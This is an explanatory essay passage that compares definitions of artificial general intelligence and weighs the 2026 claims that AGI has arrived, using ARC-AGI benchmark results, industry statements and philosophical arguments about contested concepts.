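To put the idea into practice, Chollet made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. In each pair, some rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The solver sees a new first grid and must construct the second, choosing its size and the colour of every square. Solvers get three attempts, and only an exact answer counts.

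The design follows Chollet's definition closely. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practice on one shouldn't help much with another, and 200 of the 1,000 puzzles were private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The examples given with each puzzle fix the amount of experience a solver gets. The puzzles require no language and assume only the kind of knowledge he believes people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He says a typical person can solve most of them without training.

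The score, however, is just the share of puzzles solved. It leaves out the denominator of his formula. ARC controls for experience with each puzzle, but it can't control for everything else a model learned before the test, and language models learn from more text than anyone could read.

By 2026 leading models could solve almost all of ARC-AGI-1, as *PotARCin* (2026) reports. Chollet and others had by then released ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. *PotARCin* questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. Chollet's formula measures information rather than cost, so a system that is cheap to run doesn't necessarily learn from little information.

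### An imaginary system

A hypothetical system does mathematics and programming as well as leading experts, and other written work about as well as a competent office worker. It retains nothing between sessions and often misreads pictures.

Whether the system meets **OpenAI's definition** depends on what counts as work. If work includes cooking and nursing, the system fails. If it includes only desk jobs, and "outperform" includes being cheaper, the system might pass, provided that employers could write down each morning what it needed to know. Employers could easily do this for a translator's job, but it would be very hard for a manager's.

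**Hassabis** would not call the system AGI, since he counts long-term memory and consistency as requirements. Yet it might pass his 1911 test, if a single session could last long enough, because deriving general relativity requires a great deal of mathematics and no ability to interpret photographs. **Legg** would not call it AGI either, because it can't describe a picture or remember yesterday's conversation, as people typically can.

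On the Levels of AGI grid, the system is Expert or better at mathematics and programming separately, but as a general system it would probably be only Emerging, because it can't keep a new skill. A lenient judge could rate it Competent by arguing that learning within a session is enough and that pictures and memory are a small part of "most" cognitive tasks. The ten faculties of 2026 leave less room for leniency, because the system would almost certainly fall below the human median in perception and memory.

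**Hendrycks and colleagues'** method gives the system 79 per cent, if the marking is generous. The system gets full marks, 70 points in total, for the seven abilities that depend least on vision or lasting memory. It gets 6 points for working memory, part of which is visual, 3 for visual processing and 0 for memory storage. It is brilliant at mathematics but gets only 10 points for it, the same as GPT-5, because the scale stops at a good knowledge of calculus.

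**Chollet** couldn't judge the system from the description, which covers what it can do but not how much training it took. The system might well do very well on ARC-AGI-1, where each puzzle fits into one session and developers can supply the grids as symbols instead of pictures. But a high score wouldn't show that it had learned its mathematics efficiently.

The system's developers might also let it keep a file of notes and read them at the start of every session. Burnell and colleagues would test the system with its notes, and its memory score could rise sharply. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the file another contortion.

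The system would have its best chance of qualifying under **Kurzweil's 2005 standard**. The Turing test he bet on uses only text, and each conversation takes place in one session, so the test might not reveal that the system lacks two abilities nearly everyone has. The system could pass if it also hid its skill at mathematics. Kurzweil's wider definition, which covers the full range of human intelligence, should exclude it.

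| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Physical work | Learning | Test | The imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated, probably people in the job | Most paid work | Yes, if taken literally | Not mentioned | None in the Charter | Depends on which work counts |
| Hassabis | Humanity, including its best minds | All human cognitive abilities | No | Required | General relativity from 1911 knowledge | No, but might pass the test |
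| Legg, "minimal AGI" | A typical person | What people can typically do | No | Implied | Search for tasks it fails | No |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | No | Required | No benchmark yet | Probably not, only "Emerging" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten abilities | No | Required for full marks | Adapted intelligence tests | No, 79% |
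| Chollet | A human learner | Tasks that people can learn | No | What he measures | ARC, in part | Impossible to say |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | An average educated person | The full human range, judged through language | Part of intelligence, but untested | Only within a conversation | Turing test | Could pass |

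## Has AGI arrived, as some company leaders say?

Since 2023, some researchers, investors and company leaders have said that AGI already exists. They are right if AGI only has to be general, but not if it has to do everything people can do. Several definitions fall in between, and nobody has properly tested the best models of late 2026 against most of them.

### The claims of 2023

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of GPT-4. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the team claimed that language models show a form of general intelligence because GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. The team called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of AGI. That description is hard to refute because almost any broad system could be called an incomplete version of a better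 one.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives the usual reply that better test scores don't show a system has everything general intelligence needs, because the tests cover only part of it. The Microsoft team had emphasized GPT-4's success with new problems, but Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it no points for on-the-spot reasoning.

Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford went further, claiming in an essay that AGI was already here because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas repeated the argument to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in September 2026. He said that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Developers train a language model to predict the next word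 of a text, and doing this well requires knowing grammar and a lot about the world. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to a much wider range of tasks.

Kurzweil made a similar bet on language in 2005. Musser points out that language is a separate faculty in people, since someone with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such separation, so people can ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks.

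People can ask a model for anything, but it won't necessarily do it well. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 only "Emerging AGI", which is compatible with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay. Goertzel had always accepted that an AGI might be rather unintelligent, so Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a good case by the standards of the people who spread the term. By 2023, though, most people who heard that AGI had arrived would have expected something about as capable as themselves.

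### "Figuring things out" and the argument in *Nature*

Early in 2026 the investment firm Sequoia defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, quotes the firm's reasoning that an AI can do this if it has knowledge from training, can reason with it, and can work towards an answer over many steps. Sequoia's example was an agent that spent 31 minutes on a recruiting task, trying ideas and abandoning the bad ones. The firm admitted that agents still fail, but said their failures were increasingly fixable.

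Briggs, who writes code for a living, replied that even a straight line fitted to data gives answers for numbers that weren't in the data, and nobody calls the line intelligent. He argued that an agent is only a more complicated program following its instructions. But this objection applies to every possible program, so it can't help distinguish a weak system from a strong one. A better objection is that Sequoia never said which things an AGI must figure out, which matters because even a toddler can figure out some things and no adult can figure out everything.

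Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has also suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that she cited Claude's programming, which she considered comparable to that of the company's top engineers. Excellence in one profession is weak evidence of generality, even though programming is useful in far more kinds of work than chess is.

In February 2026, *Nature* published a more careful argument, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) They started from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and asked for "sufficient" breadth and depth, using people as the clear example. They set no exact threshold, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*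 quotes them calling any such line "inevitably arbitrary".

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they used:

1. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about practical and creative matters.
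3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because few people reach it. They also argued that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, and should treat machines the same way. In their view, a machine's errors don't disqualify it, because people misremember things too. They wrote that slow learning doesn't disqualify a machine either, because someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one.

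Their best point is about fairness, since no individual can do every cognitive task, but they apply it to a standard that shifts. If the comparison is with one individual, "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" must mean the tasks one person can do, and that person can also remember last month's work. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed a related shift. The article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses a demand for physical abilities as bias in favour of humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticises the article for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

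The philosopher Edward Feser rejected the whole approach in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (Feser, 2026), where he made three objections to the definition. He argued that it is circular, because "cognitive" usually just means requiring intelligence. He also found it too broad, because a good imitation would satisfy it, much as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellowish metal. His third objection was that it lists things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, rather than defining intelligence itself. Feser defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He thinks a computer only simulates this, as a stage magician simulates magic, because it processes symbols without grasping their meaning.

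Chen and colleagues could easily answer the charge of circularity by replacing "cognitive tasks" with a list. Feser's second objection, which repeats Searle's argument, is a stronger case against using the word "intelligence" than against using "AGI", because a machine without any understanding could still meet Kurzweil's standard or OpenAI's. Feser is right, however, that the article gives no independent way to decide how much is "sufficient". The article argues well against several unfair demands on machines, but a critic with a higher standard has no reason to accept its conclusion.

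### Huang and the billion-dollar app

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, how soon an AI could essentially do his job, which Fridman defined as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Fridman suggested five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI."

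Huang reached this answer by reading the question narrowly. Fridman had specified a billion dollars, he said, "and you didn't say forever". An agent might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents each to use, and then go out of business. Huang called this possible but did not claim it had happened. He also put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". His yes therefore covered only the billion dollars and not the job, which was the harder part of Fridman's question.

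Fortune (2026) called Fridman's test "a very unusual metric". As with Suleyman's test, a system could pass it with one lucky success. Even Huang's example might not pass. Two billion people paying 50 cents each would produce $1 billion in sales, but a company about to close would hardly be worth $1 billion.

### The "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, moved toward this view more gradually. In the spring of 2026 he described himself as "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World, and expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be "jagged", the industry's usual word for uneven capability, but that even at its worst it would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

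OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said people might look back in a couple of years and date AGI's creation to about that time, perhaps to Astra itself. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross "most people's AGI threshold".

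The interviewer asked whether AGI would need a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that the important thing is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to them. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing the model or by writing itself notes. Voss would disagree, since he denies that a model with a fixed core can be AGI.

Huang went further on 6 September, writing on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang didn't mention the billion-dollar test this time. Huang did mention that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly does. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look at the test results instead of his opinion.

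AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both men's statements a few days later and found that neither gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society therefore compared Astra with the many tests researchers have proposed. It found results for some of them, but for Turing's imitation game it could point only to earlier GPT models. The society also quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but this line isn't in the published transcript of the interview it cites.

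Investors didn't act as if the economy was about to change. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide to such expectations and that real interest rates, which exclude inflation, are a better one. If people expect AI to make the economy grow faster, these rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Astra barely moved them. Halperin also cited research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases. This is decent evidence that investors don't expect an enormous boom soon. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a machine could match people at desk work for years before companies reorganised around it.

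### Astra's two scores

Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series of puzzle tests that Chollet began. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve every game, but in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

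ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried Astra in two setups and published both sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup is the same for every company's model. The model can carry notes forward but has to decide what to write down. The other setup, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

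| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better without extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the standard setup. It could evidently play the games, but it was much worse at deciding what it would need to remember. Human players have less trouble with this because they don't lose their train of thought between moves.

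Which score is fairer depends on the purpose. By Burnell and colleagues' rule about built-in tools, 99.9 per cent is the right figure. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, and Astra couldn't. Comparing models requires scores from the same setup. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that setup, still a very large improvement in two months.

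ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and recorded, for each level, the median number of moves among the players who finished. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported that efficiency no longer separated people from machines, and said it had expected this difference to remain even after machines could solve the games.

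Counting moves comes close to what Chollet wanted, but it leaves out the model's earlier training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to train on the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, have read far less and reason better. On Bach's view, Astra's efficiency is partly an illusion because its data-intensive training came before its first move. His standard is also stricter than any human-level one, since it requires a machine to learn from less than people do.

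ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. By November several other models were also close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, so anyone who treats Astra's score as proof of AGI would have to treat theirs the same way.

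The Next Web also reports that, despite Astra's huge gain on unfamiliar games, it scored 61 on a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced.

### Open problems and ordinary work

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence for AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer can check.

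Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One concerned the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot radiation becomes a black hole.

These results go far beyond what an educated adult could do. They also weaken an objection from Goertzel, who told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. A machine that could do everything Goertzel does would be at a very high human level, and it is hard to see what would count as creative in mathematics if solving a famous open problem doesn't. But AGI Society distinguishes Astra from the stronger, unreleased model that found the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof is therefore weak evidence about Astra, because the combined achievements of several systems can't show that any one of them is general.

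Astra scored lower on computer and office work. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures, including 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. These scores can't be compared directly with the mathematics score because the tests differ in difficulty, but Astra evidently still fell short on many assignments.

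The Next Web reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra did better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, on banking support, and on reasoning over long texts.

Models can also fail at things people find easy. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Brockman had conceded in the spring, before Astra, that models still struggled with some very basic tasks, R&D World reported.

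Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an older model, to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but it illustrates why autonomy, which OpenAI's Charter requires, matters, because a machine that needs this much supervision saves its user very little work.

How well AI does in tests of paid work depends heavily on how the testers set up the tasks. In 2025 OpenAI had professionals design tasks from 44 occupations, and expert graders compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. That same autumn Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave AI agents whole freelance projects. Jones (2025) reports in *AI still fails at completing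 real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. A likely reason for much of the gap, according to Transformer, is that OpenAI's tasks came with all the necessary information, whereas in many jobs people have to find out what the client wants.

Models have improved greatly since then. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to September's model, took a test using real spreadsheets and reports and got 62.5 per cent of the questions right on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the questions were all equally hard and its errors fell at random, it would get about 91 per cent right on a single try. An employer would be very pleased with that accuracy in a tool but rather worried by it in an unsupervised analyst, because one wrong step can spoil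 a whole job.

That month, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI because in many tasks some important part of its work fell well below human level. This is a fair verdict. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. When he gave the model a small USB keyboard with light-up keys and no public instructions and asked for a game console, it worked out how the keys and joystick operated and wrote six games. He also noted that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, where the computer is only part of the work.

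### Marcus's ten tasks

Before Huang's announcement, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had drawn up ten tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. One is to follow a new film and laugh in the right places, and another is to master a new video game within hours. Others include producing mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check, and books, screenplays and discoveries of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel calibre.

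The range of tasks is a strength, because a system that had specialised in examinations would fail. But Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the standard of a well-educated adult, and hardly any well-educated adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Three of the ten tasks require work at that level, so a system must succeed at one or more of them to reach eight. Chen and colleagues could fairly object that Marcus demands more of a machine than of a person.

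Models have made progress on two items on the list. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof meets the requirement for checkable mathematics, at least in that case. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly good stand-in for a new video game, though its games are much simpler than commercial ones. This progress doesn't establish that Astra would manage six more items.

Marcus argues more broadly that language models imitate intelligence and fail on unfamiliar problems. In an October 2025 lecture, reported by R&D World, he gave examples of models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or drew five hands when he asked for three. Those examples come from older models, but Brockman's remark about basic tasks suggests that Marcus was right that the models' abilities are uneven. Marcus also said that the gains from more data and computing had begun to fade, but that claim has not held up well. Astra's score on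 games it had never seen is hard to explain as imitation alone.

### Where the claim holds

The table applies the definitions to the best models of late 2026, taking each model as a whole system with its usual tools.

| Definition of AGI | Has it arrived? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: general, at any level | Yes, since about 2023 | Models can attempt almost any task someone can put into words |
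| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth like a person's | Yes, on a generous reading | They set no threshold |
| Mollick: most experts, most computer tasks | Almost | Uneven capability within tasks |
| Legg, "minimal AGI" | Probably not | Doubts about lasting memory |
| Hassabis: the full human range | No | Lasting learning and consistency |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the full human range | No | Physical skill, among other gaps |
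| OpenAI's Charter, counting physical work | No | Most manual jobs |
| OpenAI's Charter, desk work only | Not settled | No test covers most desk jobs |
| Fridman: run a billion-dollar company | Not shown | No agent is known to have done it |
| ARC Prize: learn any skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | Evidence from one kind of game |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Untested | No agreed set of tasks |
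| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 per cent | Untested | Their featured scores stop at GPT-5 |
| Kurzweil's bet with Kapor | Untested | Nobody appears to have held the test |

Legg's definition is the hardest to judge today's models against. He asks for what people can typically do, and people make careless mistakes too, so occasional failures on easy tasks might be acceptable. Memory is a bigger reason for doubt, because although a model can keep notes about yesterday's work, Astra's results in the standard setup show how much it can lose when it has to choose what to write down.

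The verdict on physical work could change as well. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built for the purpose, according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz. These tasks are much simpler than nursing or bricklaying, but the skill is surprising in a language model. A definition of AGI that excludes physical work may soon leave out something machines can do.

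## Why is there still no agreed definition, and does it matter?

More than twenty years after Goertzel and his friends chose the name, the people who build, study and pay for AGI still disagree about what it is. Some blame the concept, some blame the people who define it, and some blame the words "general" and "human-level". The cause matters because it determines whether a better definition would help. The wording of the definition also matters, because a small change can move the expected date of AGI by decades.

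### Is AGI like "art" or "democracy"?

Reasonable, well-informed people can argue about some words without ever reaching agreement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave the example of a painting. People can settle whether the artist used oils, because they agree about what oil paint is, but they can't settle in the same way whether the picture is a work of art. Gallie thought "democracy" and "social justice" worked like "art".

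Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport, a bit like skittles, that has no points and no referees. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters say that is their own side. They can point to real merits in their team's play, but they know that others disagree, and no rule could prove them right.

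He listed seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | Mostly, though some people who use it dread the result |
| The achievement has several parts, but people value it as a whole | Yes: breadth, performance, learning, autonomy |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes: Chollet puts learning first, OpenAI's Charter puts paid work first |
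| What counts can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Yes: the list of paid jobs keeps changing, for example |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs | Yes |
| All sides accept the authority of one original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop what the example achieved | Partly: it has produced better tests |

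*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) argues that AGI has several of these properties but leaves open whether it has a shared original example.

There is good evidence that the rival users know about each other. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer told Hassabis that Altman considered AGI "underdefined" and wished everyone could agree that it had already "whooshed by". Hassabis replied that AGI shouldn't become a "marketing term" and that it had always had a scientific definition, according to the transcript in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026). He also said that only a system meeting his definition would fulfil the AI field's original goal. The supporters in Gallie's example argue the same way when they claim that their team is the true heir of the first great players.

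The original example is harder to find. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and Chen et al. and Hendrycks et al. both use it. But Legg and Hutter deliberately left people out of their measure, and some critics deny that human intelligence is general at all. Gallie applied this condition leniently. He accepted "art" even though it has several independent traditions, and "democracy" even though its tradition is vague, so he might have accepted AGI too.

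But Gallie added the condition, along with the seventh, to separate contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one word for two or more ideas and only need to tell them apart. One way to check for confusion is to give each idea its own name and see whether the argument stops. Legg has named two such ideas "minimal AGI" and "full AGI". If he and Hassabis both use those names, they disagree about very little except dates.

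*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) suggests that rival definitions of AGI may be answers to different questions. For example, "human-like" intelligence means thinking the way people do, and "human-level" intelligence means thinking as well as people do. A machine could have either without the other, but researchers pursue both under the name AGI.

AGI also differs from art in that events could end the argument. Gallie wrote that no essentially contested concept ever succumbs to "a definite or judicial knock-out". A machine that learned every job, including the manual ones, faster than any person and then did it better would meet nearly all the definitions in use. Feser would still deny that it was intelligent, but few people would go on arguing about whether it was AGI. AGI is therefore a contested concept, but probably not an essentially contested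 one. The June 2026 paper is right that better test results alone won't settle the matter for today's machines, which meet some definitions and not others.

### A destination that blurs up close

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a simpler explanation, which is that the concept of AGI was always vague, but the vagueness didn't matter until machines got close. He compares AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. A driver leaving New York only needs to know which way to go, but near the coast has to choose a city, because San Francisco and San Jose are about an hour apart.

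This fits the history well. In 2007 it hardly mattered whether an AGI had to remember yesterday's conversation, because no machine could hold a decent conversation. It also explains why people argue more about the definition as machines improve, when they should be arguing less if the only problem were a lack of evidence.

But the comparison assumes that the definitions are close together relative to the distance already covered. That may be true for mental work, since Legg expects only three to six years between minimal and full AGI. A definition that includes nursing and bricklaying could take much longer to meet, in which case the comparison would not hold. It is even harder to tell how far away Chollet's definition is, because it measures how efficiently a machine learns, and a machine can become much more skilled without learning more efficiently.

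### "Human-level" is not a fixed quantity

Irving's driver at least has a real place to go. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that AGI has no location at all until someone specifies four things: a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the machine may use. Majumdar's basic measure of generality is then an average:

G(A) = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ

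Here A is the machine, and μ (mu) is the mix of tasks. B is the budget of computing, memory, time and other resources, and Π (pi) is the machine's score on one task, from 0 to 1. A stricter version uses the score the machine reaches on nearly all the tasks, say 95 per cent of them.

Suppose a machine scores 0.95 on every desk task and 0.30 on every manual task.

| Share of manual tasks in the mix | Average score | Score it reaches on at least 95% of tasks |
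|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.30 |

If the pass mark is 0.8, the same machine passes both versions with the first mix of tasks, only the average version with the second, and neither with the third. A claim that the machine is or isn't AGI is therefore incomplete without a stated mix of tasks.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a machine lose its AGI status, because there may be groups of tasks on which its performance collapses. This depends on what "small" means. If only 1 per cent of the tasks change, the average score can move by at most 0.01, so only a machine within 0.01 of the pass mark could fall below it. If every task may change slightly, for example through rewording, even a machine well above the pass mark could fail, which is a realistic worry for a system that handles one version of a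 question but not another.

Majumdar makes a similar argument against "human-level". People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools. There is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine the scores, and no fixed limit on time or help. People also do badly at things their surroundings never prepared them for, such as arithmetic on a huge scale. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition.

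The complaint is justified against most uses of the phrase since the 1950s, but it is a reason to complete the definition rather than abandon it. Doctors compare a child's height with that of other children of the same age, and the result is precise because they specify the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing machines with a specified sample of adults in much the same way. They still have to choose the tasks, and Majumdar is right that there is no natural list to copy.

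Majumdar also reports that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI, and that a system can't reliably certify itself either. This result matters less in practice. It resembles Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding almost anything interesting about what programs do. That includes whether an accounting program ever gets a sum wrong, yet companies manage to test accounting programs. Testers can similarly estimate how often a particular AI system succeeds by giving it a random sample of tasks.

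### Is human intelligence general at all?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, made a more basic objection on a podcast in December 2025. He said there is no such thing as general intelligence. People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, he said, but human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory.

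Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

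LeCun and three colleagues answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They point out that brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

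LeCun's side has the better argument about Turing machines. An old home computer could also run any program with enough time and memory, and nobody calls it generally intelligent. But Hassabis doesn't need this argument, because his definition requires only the abilities that people have, whatever fraction of all conceivable problems they cover. Most conceivable problems, such as guessing the next digit in a random sequence, interest no one. The remaining objection is to the word "general", which doesn't have to mean "able to do everything".

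Goldfeder and colleagues expected this reply and answer that the name of a field's goal matters, because believing that people are general encourages researchers to imitate people when machines could do far more. Their concern is reasonable, and Kurzweil's test illustrates it, because a machine can fail the test by being too good. But their case against the existing definitions relies too heavily on the name. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition as inconsistent because human thinking isn't truly general, even though the definition explains quite clearly what a machine must do to meet it.

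### Moving the bar and replacing a bad test

Kurzweil explained in *The Singularity Is Near* why no standard lasts. He complained that once an AI technique works, people stop calling it AI and treat it as a separate field, as they had with character recognition and speech recognition. If people treat AGI the same way, no machine will ever qualify, because each success will stop counting as progress towards AGI.

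However, people should sometimes change the standard because they have learned, as they did with chess, that a machine can pass a test without having the ability it was meant to measure. Chollet argued that preparation can raise a score, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu add that a lack of it can lower one. A system may fail a test only because the material was new to it, and nobody considers an adult unintelligent for failing an exam in a subject she has never studied. Outsiders can't tell how much training contributed to a score, because developers don't publish their full training data.

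A critic who admits that a machine has the ability in question and then demands a harder one is moving the bar. But replacing a test corrects a mistake if the critic shows that the machine passed it without having the ability, preferably by using a new test that should be easy for anyone who does. Chollet and his colleagues showed this with their second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. People could still solve the new puzzles, but Subasioglu and Subasioglu report that systems that had mastered ARC-AGI-1 scored in the low single digits. Those systems evidently hadn't learned the general skill that the first set was meant to test.

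*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests some rules for honest revision. Testers should publish the threshold before they see the results, record any changes, and apply the new version only to later systems. The change to ARC-AGI-2 was exemplary by these rules, but scores on the two versions still aren't comparable, so even a justified change makes it harder to measure how far AI has come.

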